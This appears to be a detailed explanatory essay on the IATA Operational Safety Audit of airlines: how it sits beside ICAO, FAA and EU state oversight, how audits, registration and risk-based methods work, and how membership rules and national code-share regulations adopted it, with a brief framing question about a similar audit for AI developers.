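# The IATA Operational Safety Audit: an airline-run check beside state oversight, and whether AI developers could run one

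## Who oversees airline safety, and why airlines set up their own audit

The IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) is a recurring safety audit of airlines. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the global airline trade association, owns the programme and keeps a public registry of the airlines that have passed. According to IATA (2026), the registry held 449 airlines in May 2026, 94 of them not IATA members, and the audit manual contained 916 standards. Each of these airlines is also licensed by a government, which can ground it. The industry created IOSA as a second check alongside this legal oversight, and companies that develop advanced AI could in principle create something similar. Airlines wanted their own audit because government oversight has a weakness and because they had begun to sell seats on each other's aircraft.

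### The chain of responsibility

The law on airline safety oversight rests on the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944. Article 1, in the text on the legal database PacLII, recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Under that article alone, each country could insist on inspecting every foreign airline against its own rules, and an airline serving forty countries would have to satisfy forty sets of rules. The rest of the Convention is largely meant to prevent this.

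States agree on minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits them to make their rules as uniform as practicable. ICAO publishes the standards as annexes to the Convention, including Annex 1 on personnel licensing, Annex 6 on the operation of aircraft and Annex 8 on airworthiness. A state may depart from a standard, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO of the difference.

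Each state then writes the standards into its own law and applies them to its own airlines. To carry passengers or cargo commercially, an airline needs an air operator certificate, a licence that its home state grants after checking its organisation, training, maintenance and procedures. The state must then keep inspecting the airline. The aircraft may be registered in a different state, which has its own duties, mainly over the aircraft's airworthiness. ICAO (2005) summarised both sets of duties in a study of what economic liberalisation meant for safety and security.

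Other states normally accept the result. Under Article 33 they must recognise a foreign airworthiness certificate or crew licence if the rules behind it meet ICAO's minimum, and Annex 6 applies the same principle to the air operator certificate. A government that lets a foreign airline land is therefore relying on inspections that another government was supposed to carry out, usually without having seen any of them.

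### Where the chain breaks

ICAO divides a state's oversight into eight "critical elements". The state must set up five of them, which are aviation legislation, operating regulations, an authority with money and staff, qualified technical personnel, and guidance for inspectors. It uses these to carry out the other three, which are licensing, continuing surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems. ICAO's auditors ask each state a long list of standard questions, and the state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

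States do better at writing rules than at enforcing them. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the world average at the end of 2024 was 78.3 per cent for legislation, 63.1 for surveillance and 57.1 for resolving safety problems. In ICAO's Western and Central African region, the average was 82.6 per cent for legislation and 35.7 for resolving safety problems. So a state can have good aviation laws but lack most of what it needs to make airlines fix safety problems.

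Much of this is due to shortages of staff and money. ICAO found that 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical people, partly because airlines and other employers pay more. In 35 per cent, there is no effective mechanism for giving the authority enough funding. As a result, 45 per cent of states have not finished setting up a surveillance programme for the airlines they certify, and about 40 per cent have no working procedure for graduated penalties, such as fines and suspensions, when an airline leaves a known deficiency uncorrected.

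Most states also lack an independent accident investigation authority; only 44 per cent have one. In states without one, investigators may lack full control of the evidence or may take instructions, possibly from the civil aviation authority whose oversight is in question.

A foreign government also cannot easily tell which certificates to doubt, because about 80 per cent of states have trouble identifying their significant departures from ICAO standards and publishing them in the official handbook that foreign operators consult. A state short of inspectors may delegate tasks to a regional body, another state or even a trade association, but ICAO holds that the state remains responsible and still needs enough staff of its own to deal with whoever does the work.

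These figures cover 2022 to 2024, two decades after IOSA began. But the world averages for all eight elements were lower in 2014, so state oversight was probably no better around 2000.

### Three checks on the chain

The United States acted on the problem first. In August 1992, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up procedures for examining foreign carriers, and in September 1994 it began publishing its findings, according to a 2022 FAA notice. The programme, now called International Aviation Safety Assessment, covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats jointly with US airlines. The FAA looks at "a country's ability, not the ability of individual air carriers", according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*.

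The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* set out two ratings. A country is in Category 1 if its aviation authority licenses and oversees airlines to ICAO standards, and in Category 2 if it lacks the necessary laws, technical expertise, trained staff or inspector guidance, or if its records and surveillance are inadequate. A Category 2 country's airlines may continue any existing service to the United States at its current level under closer FAA surveillance, but they may not expand it. They may not start new service unless they hire aircraft and crew from an acceptable carrier.

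Rosenkrans (2010) reported in *Delving Into IOSA*, from a symposium the US National Transportation Safety Board held in October 2010, that a downgrade also suspends joint selling between US airlines and that country's airlines. By that December the FAA had assessed 102 countries and placed 22 in Category 2. John Barbagallo, who managed the FAA's international programmes, said it had pulled more than 100 countries into compliance "because the program has teeth". That number is hard to reconcile with the FAA's own tally, but the mechanism he described, in which airlines lose money when their state neglects its inspectors, is plausible.

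ICAO's own check, the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), began in 1999 and produced the scores above. It has covered 187 of ICAO's 193 member states. When ICAO finds that a state is letting a certificate holder operate below minimum requirements, and that this poses an immediate risk to international aviation, it declares a Significant Safety Concern and sends the details to every member state. The other states then decide what to do. ICAO does not audit airlines, and it refers people who ask whether a particular airline is safe to the travel advisories of national or regional authorities.

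The third check, the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, applies to individual airlines. Under a 2005 regulation, it names those that are banned from European Union airspace or may fly there only under restrictions. Experts from the member states advise the Commission on each update. The Commission can ban a single airline for its own failings, or every airline from a state whose aviation authority cannot meet its obligations. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) announced a ban on one carrier, Air Express Algeria, and cleared all the airlines of Kyrgyzstan in recognition of the state's progress over 20 years. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* put the new total at 154 banned airlines, made up of 126 from 16 states with inadequate oversight, 22 from Russia and six others.

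| Check | Run by | Since | Judges | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USOAP | ICAO | 1999 | States | ICAO informs all member states, which decide what to do |
| US rating of foreign authorities | FAA | 1992 | States | The state's airlines cannot start or expand their own flights to the US |
| EU Air Safety List | European Commission | 2006 | States and individual airlines | A ban or restrictions in EU airspace |

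The Commission first published its list in 2006, three years after IOSA began, so when IATA was designing its audit, both existing programmes graded governments. An airline could look up whether a foreign regulator was competent, but not whether a particular foreign airline was well run, and the first doesn't settle the second, since a good regulator can oversee a poorly run airline and vice versa.

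### Ninety audits or ten

Airlines had a pressing reason to want that second piece of information. In a code-share, one airline sells seats on another airline's flights under its own flight number. The passenger buys from a familiar airline but boards a plane that the partner flies and maintains and the partner's government inspects. If it crashes, the reputation of the airline that sold the ticket suffers too. The three global airline alliances, whose members code-share heavily with one another, all formed between 1997 and 2000.

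Rosenkrans reported that several speakers at the 2010 symposium said airlines typically do not ask regulators for their assessments of other airlines. An airline that wanted to know about a partner generally sent its own auditors with its own checklist. Another airline with the same partner sent different auditors with a different checklist, and neither could make much use of the other's results.

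Suppose ten airlines all code-share with one another and each audits every partner once per cycle. Each airline carries out nine audits, so the group needs 10 × 9 = 90. If all ten accept a single audit of each airline against an agreed checklist, the group needs 10. For *n* airlines the numbers are *n*(*n* − 1) and *n*, so the number of redundant audits grows quickly with the size of the group. Thirty airlines would need 870 separate audits, or 30 shared ones.

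Being audited takes an airline a lot of work. US Airways told the symposium that its next IOSA audit would take five auditors five days, and that full-time staff spent six to eight months preparing for each one. An audit by a partner airline may well have taken less work, but nine in a cycle would still have kept a safety department busy.

Actual code-share networks are much sparser than the ten-airline example, so the saving was smaller. IATA estimated that by the end of September 2010, when auditors had completed 1,004 IOSA audits, the programme had spared airlines 1,810 audits of their code-share partners. That is about 1.8 partner audits avoided for each shared audit, compared with nine in the example. Some airlines also kept doing their own checks. United Airlines, for example, used the IOSA results but audited its partners itself in the years between IOSA audits. Even by the estimate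 of IATA, which runs the programme, the duplication was a substantial nuisance but far smaller than in the theoretical worst case.

### The design and launch of IOSA

IATA's solution was to have accredited audit firms apply one set of standards and to let the audited airline release its report to any partner. Rosenkrans, writing at the end of 2010, said the programme came on line ten years earlier, well before the first audits, so the design work seems to have begun around 2000.

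Regulators helped draft the audit. IATA says it developed the audit with several bodies, including the aviation authorities of Australia, the United States, Canada and the European Union. The European authority, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, only opened in September 2003, so it must have contributed mostly after the first version. The American role is better documented. The FAA gave input from the start, and in 2010 Barbagallo said that the agency sat on every committee with IATA, assessed every code-share audit IATA conducted, and audited IATA itself.

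The drafters took most of their material from existing rules. Jim Anderson, IATA's senior audit adviser, said IATA went beyond ICAO's standards and US and European regulations only where it could identify a legitimate safety issue. It also had to avoid any requirement that a large share of the world's airlines could not meet. These constraints made the checklist acceptable to airlines everywhere, but they also limited how far its standards could exceed what the law already required.

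According to the encyclopedia article *IATA Operational Safety Audit*, IATA wanted the programme to improve operational safety through a globally accepted audit and to improve efficiency by "eliminating redundant audits". Anderson called code-sharing "the original driver" of the programme. *What the future holds for IOSA* (2023), by the insurance broker Gallagher, likewise says it began as a way for code-share partners to monitor each other's compliance. Both accounts are retrospective, but they agree, and neither presents IOSA as a remedy for weak governments. Anderson stressed that IATA never meant it to be "pseudo-regulatory". The standards were voluntary, and a state could use the audit to complement what its regulator did by law.

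At the symposium, Deborah Hersman, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, asked the airlines why the regulatory standard was not sufficient. Mark Lennon of British Airways and Michael Quiello of United replied that IOSA covered areas that regulation did not address. In most countries, for example, the aviation authority does not regulate ground handling, the loading and servicing of aircraft at the airport. IOSA therefore filled a gap that existed under strong regulators as well as weak ones. Lennon added that the regulatory structure came from a different time, and that international rules varied too much to serve as a common standard.

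IATA launched the audit in September 2003. Qatar Airways was the first airline to go through it and to join the registry, according to IATA (2023). US Airways had its first audit the same month.

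## How the audit works

IATA runs the audit under two manuals. The *IOSA Standards Manual* contains the requirements an airline has to meet. IATA's *IOSA Program Manual* (2024) sets out the procedure, from the qualifications of auditors to the grounds for taking an airline off the registry. The procedure has changed most in the last few years. IATA has stopped using outside audit firms, and its auditors no longer check every requirement at every renewal.

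### The Standards Manual

IATA calls its requirements IOSA Standards and Recommended Practices, or ISARPs. They cover eight areas: organisation and management, flight operations, operational control and dispatch (planning and monitoring flights from the ground), engineering and maintenance, cabin operations, ground handling, cargo, and security. IATA reports 916 "standards" in its 2026 fact sheet. That figure probably includes the recommended practices, because IATA's *Risk-Based IOSA Executive Brief* gives a combined total of more than 900.

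IATA normally publishes a new edition each April and applies it to audits from the following January. In the 2026 edition, the 18th, IATA upgraded several recommended practices to standards. The next edition takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the new edition of the accompanying glossary, the *Reference Manual for Audit Programs* (IATA, 2026).

According to IATA's *IOSA Standards Manual* (2023), a standard always contains the word "shall" and a recommended practice always contains "should". If an airline does not meet a standard, the auditor records a Finding, and the airline must correct the problem to get or keep its registration. If it does not meet a recommended practice, the auditor records an Observation. The airline must then explain the root cause but does not have to correct the problem.

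Recommended practices often become standards later. In the 2023 edition, all four new flight-operations standards had been recommended practices. When IATA considers upgrading a practice, it looks at how many airlines already follow it. Airlines therefore get some warning, and IATA avoids imposing a rule that much of the industry would fail.

IATA takes most requirements from the ICAO annexes. When it draws on both European and American regulations for a standard, its own rules require it to adopt the less stringent of the two. A new standard with no basis in the annexes should be supported by a formal risk assessment. An airline that already complies with strict regulations at home will therefore find few technically harder requirements in the manual, except in areas its regulator may not cover, such as ground handling.

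### "Documented" and "implemented"

To conform with a provision, an airline must have both documented and implemented it. For example, in the 2023 edition of the manual, IATA added an item to cabin operations provision CAB 3.2.10 under which cabin crew do not leave trolleys unattended in the aisle during flight.

The airline has documented the trolley rule if it appears in a controlled document, one that the airline formally issues, keeps up to date and distributes to the people who need it. The cabin crew operations manual is the obvious place. A supervisor's assurance that everyone knows the rule would not be enough.

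The airline has implemented the rule if its crews follow it. For every provision, auditors must interview relevant staff, including non-managers. An auditor might ask a flight attendant what happens to the trolley when a passenger falls ill during the meal service, look for the rule in training records, or watch a crew at work. An airline does not conform if the rule is in its manual but crews leave trolleys unattended in the aisle. It also fails to conform if its crews are careful but the rule isn't written down, because nothing ensures that new crew will learn it.

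Documentation is much easier to check than implementation. An auditor can read the whole passage on trolleys but can see only a tiny sample of the airline's flights, and the crews may well know that an auditor is on board. With some exemptions, IATA requires every audit to include each of its "mandatory observations" at least once, including a flight and a simulator session. IATA's *IOSA Audit Handbook Procedures and Guidance* (2023) treats the assessments of documentation and implementation separately, with different remote-working methods for each.

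### A first audit

An airline that wants to join the registry needs an air operator certificate and at least one aircraft of a type the audit covers. It does not have to be an IATA member. It applies, pays a fee and signs an audit agreement. IATA's *Initial Audit Application Form* (2023) listed a non-refundable fee of $1,000.

Much of the work comes before the auditors arrive. IATA tells the airline to audit itself against the Standards Manual early enough to fix any problems it finds. At least three weeks before the audit, the airline must submit its operational manuals and a list that matches each provision to a passage in them. The auditors read this material and record a preliminary assessment before they travel.

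IATA plans at least 30 auditor-days for a single airline. US Airways described an audit in 2010 that took five auditors five days, or 25 auditor-days. The on-site part takes about five days and has to happen at the airline's operational headquarters or main base, in a week when the airline is flying. Where the airline has outsourced a function such as maintenance or ground handling, the auditors visit the contractor if they can. Otherwise they check how well the airline supervises the contractor.

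Auditors must tie each Finding to a specific provision and to factual evidence, and they discuss it with the airline during the visit to try to reach agreement. IATA can terminate the audit if the airline unduly pressures or obstructs the team. The visit ends with a closing meeting, and most later deadlines are counted from that date.

The airline has 45 days from the closing meeting to agree a corrective action plan with IATA, and one year from the meeting to correct every Finding. The plan must give the root cause of each Finding and a permanent remedy. A suitably qualified auditor, the lead auditor or another authorised person at IATA verifies each correction and records the evidence for it. After a quality check of the report, IATA adds the airline to the registry.

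The audit has no pass mark. An airline with 60 Findings gets the same registration as an airline with none, provided it corrects all 60 in time. IATA discourages airlines from advertising an audit with no Findings as a mark of success. Registration therefore shows that an airline corrected any Findings, but not how many it had.

Registration lasts 24 months, but for a new airline IATA counts from the closing meeting, not from the day the airline joins the registry. The airline in the example must therefore renew by 1 March 2028, however long it takes to correct its Findings. It gets 20 months on the registry if it corrects them in four months, and 12 if it takes the full year.

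### Renewal, suspension and removal

To keep the same anniversary, the airline must hold the closing meeting of its renewal audit no more than 180 days before its registration expires, which means no earlier than 3 September 2027. It should correct all its Findings at least 15 days before the expiry date, to leave time for the quality check. That gives it at most 165 days to correct them, less than half the time it had after its first audit. If it misses the expiry date, IATA removes it from the registry.

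IATA can extend the deadline by up to 120 days for "extenuating circumstances". On a renewal, it can also accept a temporary fix for up to 180 days, usually because the permanent one depends on an outside party such as a supplier or a regulator. The public registry carries a note in both cases. For designated provisions, IATA also allows Active Implementation, in which a detailed plan counts as conformity while the airline is still carrying it out. So a registered airline may still be working towards a few of the requirements.

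Between audits, the airline must monitor its own conformity through internal audits and update its profile on IATA's online platform every six months. It has 30 days to report any accident, serious incident, sanction by a regulator, restriction on its certificate, takeover or financial difficulty. IATA may also act on information from other sources.

After such a report, IATA can leave the registration unchanged, mark it as provisional, suspend it, remove the airline from the registry or order a verification audit at the airline's expense. A verification audit may cover only part of the operation, and the airline has at most 90 days to correct the Findings unless IATA adjusts the period. The airline keeps full registration status during the verification audit, with a note on the registry. It loses that status if IATA suspends it, as happens when, for example, its government suspends its operating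 certificate.

After an accident, a senior IATA executive decides whether to order a new audit, and the airline does not automatically lose its place on the registry. An airline can contest its removal, first with IATA's managers and, after 60 days, through arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. IATA cannot remove the airline until that process is over, though it notes the dispute on the registry.

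### Who audits, and who pays

For most of the programme's history, IATA accredited outside firms, called audit organisations, to carry out the audits. When there were only four of them, including United Airlines, David Learmount reported in *Flight International* that they bid around $150,000 for an audit. It is unclear whether that included the $15,000 handling fee IATA received. Widerøe, a small Norwegian carrier, complained that airlines of its size could not afford the audit, and that most of the $600 standards manual repeated European rules it already followed.

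By 2023 airlines could no longer freely choose their auditor. IATA assigned an audit organisation to each applicant. The airline could reject the first one assigned for any reason, but needed a good reason to reject the second. IATA also asked on the application form whether the airline's parent group owned an audit organisation, and whether the airline had bought consulting or training from one in the past two years.

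IATA planned to phase out the audit organisations by the end of 2024, and under the rules in force since October 2024 only IATA may conduct audits. It now engages the auditors directly. An airline may object to one member of its audit team without giving a reason, provided it does so at least 90 days before the audit. IATA will then try to find a replacement.

The airline pays the full cost to IATA, which will not start work until it has the money. *ISSA and IOSA*, an undated information sheet from ALTA, an association of Latin American airlines, puts the price of an initial audit at around $75,000 plus the auditors' travel and expenses. IATA advertises a 20 per cent discount for its members, which would be worth about $15,000 at that price. When it took over the audits, IATA said fees would stay the same but airlines would pay for the auditors' travel and accommodation. IATA writes the standards,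 employs or contracts the auditors and takes payment from the airlines they judge, which implies a conflict of interest.

Most of the auditors are experienced airline people. Under the 2024 rules, candidates must have worked for at least five years in the areas the audit covers and conducted at least ten aviation audits. Flight operations auditors must have held an airline transport pilot's licence, flown transport aircraft for at least five years, and spent two years in a role such as flight operations manager, instructor or government inspector. New auditors first observe an audit and then conduct part of one under supervision.

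To stay on the approved list, an auditor must normally complete three audits a year, pass an annual test and satisfy an evaluator at least once every two years. Auditors may not audit an airline if they have a financial interest in it, have a close relative who works there, or have consulted for it in the past two years. IATA can suspend or remove an auditor for gross errors of assessment, and it can declare an audit invalid if it learns of a conflict of interest.

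IATA carries out nearly all of these checks on its own work. Its quality assurance staff, who work separately from the programme's managers, examine selected reports and can observe audits remotely. Outside scrutiny includes the programme's certification under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. IATA also lets qualified outside bodies review its management system if they can show a need, and in 2010 the FAA was auditing IATA too.

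### Who may read the report

The audit report belongs to the airline. It contains the completed checklist, a summary, the sources of information and a record of each correction. IATA stores it and controls access on the airline's behalf.

| Record | Who may see it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry and any notes on it | Anyone | None |
| Audit report | Partner airlines and other interested parties | The airline's consent and a confidentiality agreement with IATA |
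| Audit report | Regulators | The airline's consent, or a legal duty in its home state |
| Maturity report from a renewal audit | The airline | None |
| Priority given to each provision in a renewal audit | The auditors | None |

IATA refuses to share an audit report with any interested party that could be legally compelled to publish it. It may compile statistics from the reports, but only ones that do not identify any airline. The public can therefore learn that an airline is registered, and that its status is provisional or suspended, but not what the auditors found.

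A partner airline can see the Findings and how the audited airline corrected them, which is far more useful for deciding whether to code-share. However, IATA takes no responsibility for that decision. An airline that relies on a shared report bears the same responsibility as if it had done the audit itself, and it has to keep monitoring its partner between audits. The sharing rules cover the audit report and the audited airline's operational profile, but have no equivalent provision for the maturity report. A partner may therefore learn that an airline's safety management system meets the standards, but not how well IATA's auditors thought it worked.

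### From one checklist to a tailored audit

In the original method, auditors checked every airline against the whole manual every two years. This made audits comparable and easy to share, but the method had two faults.

One problem was that the audit gave only a snapshot, so an airline could prepare intensively, pass, and let its standards slip until it began preparing for the next audit. In about 2015, IATA responded with Enhanced IOSA, which required airlines to audit themselves against the ISARPs during the two years of registration and give the outside auditors a record of the results, called a conformance report. IATA wanted airlines to conform continuously, and the visiting auditors to spend more of their time on what the airline did in practice. But Enhanced IOSA relied on the airline's own auditors, who are likely to be weakest at the airlines that most need checking. The current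 rules still require internal audits.

The other fault was that a uniform checklist leaves auditors little time for each provision. The present minimum is 30 auditor-days of eight hours each, so checking all 916 provisions would leave less than 16 minutes for each. Some provisions do not apply to every airline, and large airlines may get more days, but the auditors would still give minor paperwork much the same attention as pilot training. IATA describes this as a "one-size-fits-all" approach.

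In 2022 IATA began moving to a risk-based version of the audit, in which auditors examine fewer provisions in more depth. IATA first rates each provision as high, medium or low priority for the whole industry. It then adjusts the ratings for each airline based on its type of operation, recent safety events and audit history. Airlines do not see the ratings, so they cannot prepare only for the provisions auditors will concentrate on. The auditors review documents and records off site before they visit. First-time applicants still get a full audit on site.

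The risk-based version also includes a maturity assessment. A conventional audit checks whether an airline has, for example, a safety management system, which is a set of processes for identifying hazards, assessing the risks and acting on them. The maturity assessment rates how well that system works against set criteria. An airline must reach a baseline level of conformity to renew its registration. IATA says the assessment is not meant for ranking airlines, but it has said that high performers might one day go longer between audits.

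The old and new methods ran side by side for a while. IATA's *IPM Edition 16 Temporary Revision 1*, from early 2024, assigned the standard audits to audit organisations and the initial and risk-based ones to IATA. ASQS, an aviation safety software company, counted more than 100 risk-based audits in 2024. IATA reports 229 for 2025.

The 2025 figure of 229 risk-based audits suggests that the changeover is nearly complete. With 449 airlines on the registry and a two-year cycle, IATA would expect to do about 225 renewals a year. Airlines that last renewed under the old method in late 2024 come due again in late 2026. By the end of 2026, almost every airline on the registry should have had either a risk-based audit or a recent initial one.

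IATA says the risk-based audits of 2025 found twice as many non-conformities on average as conventional ones, even though they covered fewer standards. ASQS gave a ratio of three to one for 2024. IATA suggests that an airline with more Findings than before has not necessarily become less safe, and that better audit methods may account for the difference. This is probably right, since it is hard to see why so many airlines would have deteriorated at once. If so, the conventional audits, on which the registry relied for two decades, were missing a large share of non-conformities.

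It is unclear how serious the extra findings are. Auditors now concentrate on the areas where they expect trouble, so the higher count is partly a result of the method, and a count alone does not distinguish a missing signature from a dangerous gap in training. A drawback of this approach is that auditors no longer check every provision at every renewal, so a partner airline reading the latest report cannot assume that all of them were checked recently.

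### What the audit does not cover

The audit applies to airlines that operate at least one multi-engine, two-pilot aeroplane with a maximum take-off weight above 5,700 kilograms, a threshold almost every airliner exceeds. It excludes helicopters, seaplanes, and aircraft with piston engines, a single engine or a single pilot. Airlines that fly only small aircraft can take a simpler assessment, for which ALTA quoted $16,000. Just 13 airlines had registered under it by April 2026.

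With IATA's approval, an airline's registration can exclude specific routes or other clearly defined parts of its operation that do not meet the standards, and the airline can get an exemption for aircraft that the auditors cannot include at the time. It cannot exclude aircraft on the grounds that they are too old to upgrade.

The audit has a larger limit because IATA's standards include only those ICAO requirements that apply, directly or indirectly, to the airline itself. Auditors check whether an aircraft carries the required equipment and whether the airline maintains it properly, but they take the government's certification of the design as given. An airline can therefore meet every standard while flying an aircraft with a dangerous design flaw. Similarly, auditors can examine how pilots respond to an air traffic controller's instructions, but not the controller's training or the radar.

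The audit also does not assess the state regulator. An airline needs a valid air operator certificate to be eligible, but IATA does not check how carefully the government inspected the airline before issuing it. The auditors work from manuals that the regulator has approved or accepted where the law requires it. If the regulator has temporarily relaxed a rule and published the exemption through ICAO, IATA can treat the airline as conforming while it carries out a plan to comply. For an airline from a state with few inspectors, the audit may be the most thorough outside examination it ever gets, but the auditors visit for about a week every two years, and its own government supervises it between visits.

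## How the audit became a membership condition and entered national rules

IOSA was voluntary for its first three years, and most of IATA's own members were not on the registry. According to IATA, the registry held 102 airlines in June 2006, including 89 of the association's 261 members. Another hundred members had started the audit process but not finished it.

That month the airlines made the audit compulsory for themselves when IATA's annual general meeting in Paris resolved that every member must be on the registry. New members would have to pass the audit before joining, and existing members were given deadlines. The vote seems to have confirmed a policy IATA's management had already settled, since IATA was describing the audit as a condition of membership in March. Aviation Week's *IATA makes IOSA certification condition for membership* mentions "plenty of protest" against the requirement,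 mainly from African carriers.

### The deadlines and who missed them

Existing members had to pass three milestones by the end of 2008. A member that missed one lost its membership 90 days later. IATA published the results in April 2009:

| Deadline | What a member had to have done | Expelled | Resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2006 | Signed a contract for an audit | 6 | 0 |
| 31 December 2007 | Completed the audit | 3 | 3 |
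| 31 December 2008 | Corrected all Findings and joined the registry | 1 | 8 |

In January 2007, 117 of IATA's roughly 250 members had not yet been audited, though all but six had hired a firm to do it, FlightGlobal reported. IATA expelled the six. Giovanni Bisignani, its director general, called them "very small airlines" that few people would have heard of. He expected the last deadline to be the hardest, because airlines would have to fix any problems the auditors had found. IATA thought carriers in Africa, Latin America and Indonesia would struggle most, according to a later FlightGlobal report.

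To keep its members, IATA also spent $3 million on a programme that helped 180 airlines prepare for the audit through trial assessments and training. It budgeted $8 million in 2009 to pay for members' audits.

By April 2009 all 224 remaining members were on the registry, a large increase from 89 less than three years earlier. The rate reached 100 per cent partly because the 21 airlines that had not made it onto the registry were no longer members, though IATA presented the result as a great achievement for safety. Only one of the 21 was expelled for failing to correct its Findings. The others never signed a contract, never finished the audit, or resigned first. The rule therefore removed airlines that could not or would not go through the process, and their removal is little evidence of how many would have failed to meet the audit's standards. Membership fell by 37 in total over the period,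 so other airlines must have left for unrelated reasons, such as mergers and bankruptcies.

### What an airline loses, and why outsiders register

An airline that leaves IATA loses its vote at the annual meeting, its say in the industry standards that members set for matters such as ticketing and baggage, and its member discounts. It keeps its operating licence. It can also keep using many of IATA's commercial services, including the clearing house through which airlines settle what they owe one another, because these are open to non-members. For a small airline with few international partners, expulsion was probably more of an embarrassment than a threat to the business.

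An airline that loses its registration can lose more than its IATA membership, because other organisations rely on the registry too. Airlines use it to choose code-share partners. According to IATA, it is also the established standard for charters and for wet leases, in which one airline hires an aircraft with its crew. The African Airlines Association, a separate trade body, admits only airlines that have passed IOSA or IATA's simpler assessment for small operators, according to its safety policy (AFRAA, 2023). Some governments require the audit whether or not an airline belongs to IATA.

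These incentives have kept a steady group of non-member airlines on the registry. It listed 84 of them in 2009 and 94 in May 2026, while the number of registered IATA members grew from 224 to 355. In June 2025, however, the registry held 81 non-members and 359 members, according to IATA's *Use of risk-based auditing in industry and potential benefits for State oversight* (2025), so by May 2026 the number of non-members had risen by 13 and the number of members had fallen by four.

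IATA says that all its members are on the audit registry and must stay on it. But in September 2024 it said it represented over 370 airlines and counted only 344 members on the registry. One of the numbers may have been out of date, or the rule may allow exceptions that IATA does not publicize.

### Governments that require the audit

States began writing IOSA into their own rules in the same months of 2006. They have since used it in three ways, each giving the audit a different legal weight.

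| Legal effect | Example | Who must still check the airline | Who can see the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state requires the audit for a licence or a route | Egypt, 2006 | The licensing state | The state, if the airline consents or national law compels it |
| The regulator accepts it in place of another audit | US code-shares, since 2004 | The airline's home state, and the US airline selling the seats | The US airline, and the FAA on review |
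| The regulator treats it as one input to its own oversight | Brazil, 2024 | The regulator | The regulator, on the same terms as in Egypt |

Chile was the first to announce a mandate. In March 2006 the general in charge of its aviation authority said Chile would change its regulations within the year to make IOSA "a requirement for AOC applications" (AOC stands for air operator certificate). Egypt followed in May with more detailed terms. Every airline registered in Egypt had to undergo the audit by the end of 2006 and again every two years, and every new applicant for a certificate "must successfully complete an IOSA", in IATA's summary of the rule.

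Taken literally, that last condition would be impossible to meet today, because IATA now audits only airlines that already hold a certificate. The same month, the Arab Civil Aviation Commission, a regional body of 16 states, recommended a more workable version in a non-binding resolution. It urged its members to give a new airline two years from the issue of its certificate to obtain IOSA registration, and to require registration from any foreign airline using their airports.

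By 2009 IATA listed nine countries that had "mandated IOSA in national legislation": Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Egypt, Madagascar, Mexico, Panama, Syria and Turkey. It's unclear how strict these mandates were or how many are still in force. Fifteen years later Brazil signed an agreement under which the audit would "support and complement" its regulator's work, which suggests that either Brazil had dropped its mandate or IATA had counted weaker arrangements as mandates in 2009.

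A mandate of this kind adds a condition to the licence, but the state must still certify and inspect the airline under the Chicago Convention. Bisignani made the same point when he urged other governments to copy the nine, saying, "Safety oversight is a government responsibility." A mandate also does not automatically give the regulator the audit report, so a state that wants to read the Findings without the airline's consent must write that into its law too.

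### The US code-share programme

The United States has never required IOSA, but it accepts the audit in place of one that a US airline would otherwise have to carry out.

A US airline that wants to sell seats on a foreign airline's flights, an arrangement called a code-share, needs approval from the US Department of Transportation, which must find the arrangement to be in the public interest. The US airline must also audit its foreign partner before the code-share starts. In July 2004 the government agreed that an IOSA audit could meet this requirement. USINFO (2004), a US government news service, reported that US carriers would not need a separate audit if the partner had passed IOSA within the previous two years, but would still have to certify the result to the FAA.

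Guidelines from the US Department of Transportation (2006) normally required the foreign airline's home country to be in the FAA's Category 1. They also required the US airline to have an audit programme that the FAA had accepted. To rely on an industry audit such as IOSA, the US airline had to identify which parts of it covered the ICAO standards on personnel licensing, aircraft operation, airworthiness and dangerous goods.

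Once the foreign airline had corrected all the ICAO-related findings, the US airline's director of safety signed a compliance statement, which had to say that the partner's operations "meet all applicable ICAO standards". The FAA reviewed the audit report, compared it with whatever else it knew about the foreign airline, and advised the Department of Transportation, which made the decision. The audit was valid for 24 months. During that time the US airline had to keep watching its partner's accident rate, finances, management turnover and fleet age, among other things.

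The audit replaced one step in a longer process. If the FAA downgraded the partner's home country to Category 2, the code-share could not continue, even if the partner had a good audit result.

The FAA could read the whole report but did not usually receive a copy. Michael Quiello of United Airlines said in 2010 that he signed a statement that the partner had passed IOSA and sent it to the FAA, adding, "We don't send the whole report" (Flight Safety Foundation, 2010). This probably complied with the guidelines, which asked the airline to make each report available for FAA staff to read, either electronically or at a place of the airline's choosing. The guidelines also asked airlines to tell the FAA about audits that a partner had failed.

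GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined a sample of the reports the FAA had reviewed between 2000 and 2004. It found that the FAA lacked proper controls for ensuring that its reviewers were qualified and for verifying that foreign airlines had corrected their problems. The FAA also let airlines leave findings open if they were not "safety-critical", a term it had not defined. The 2006 guidelines were partly a response to GAO's review, and GAO marked its recommendation on closing findings as implemented.

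The guidelines were stricter than IOSA in two respects. A compliance statement could not rest on "future actions planned to be completed", whereas IATA today accepts such plans for certain provisions. A US airline that followed the 2006 wording would have to check whether any part of its partner's registration depended on such a plan. The guidelines also recommended that audit firms have no financial dealings with the foreign airline they were auditing. The audited airline pays for an IOSA audit, so the audit appears not to meet this recommendation, but the department accepted it anyway.

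The government has revised the guidelines several times since. The FAA's approvals now come under Revision 6, from December 2015, according to its *Foreign Operator Lists*. The US airline must still audit its partner first, according to the US Department of Transportation's current website.

### Europe's two sets of rules

European law has separate rules for selling seats on a foreign airline and for letting that airline fly to Europe, and IOSA has a different role in each.

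The EU's code-share rule resembles the American one. An EU airline may enter a code-share with an airline from outside the EU only after checking that the other airline meets ICAO standards, and it must keep checking afterwards. Either the EU airline or an outside provider can carry out the audits, and *FAQ n.19539* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that this includes "the possibility of using industry standards such as IOSA".

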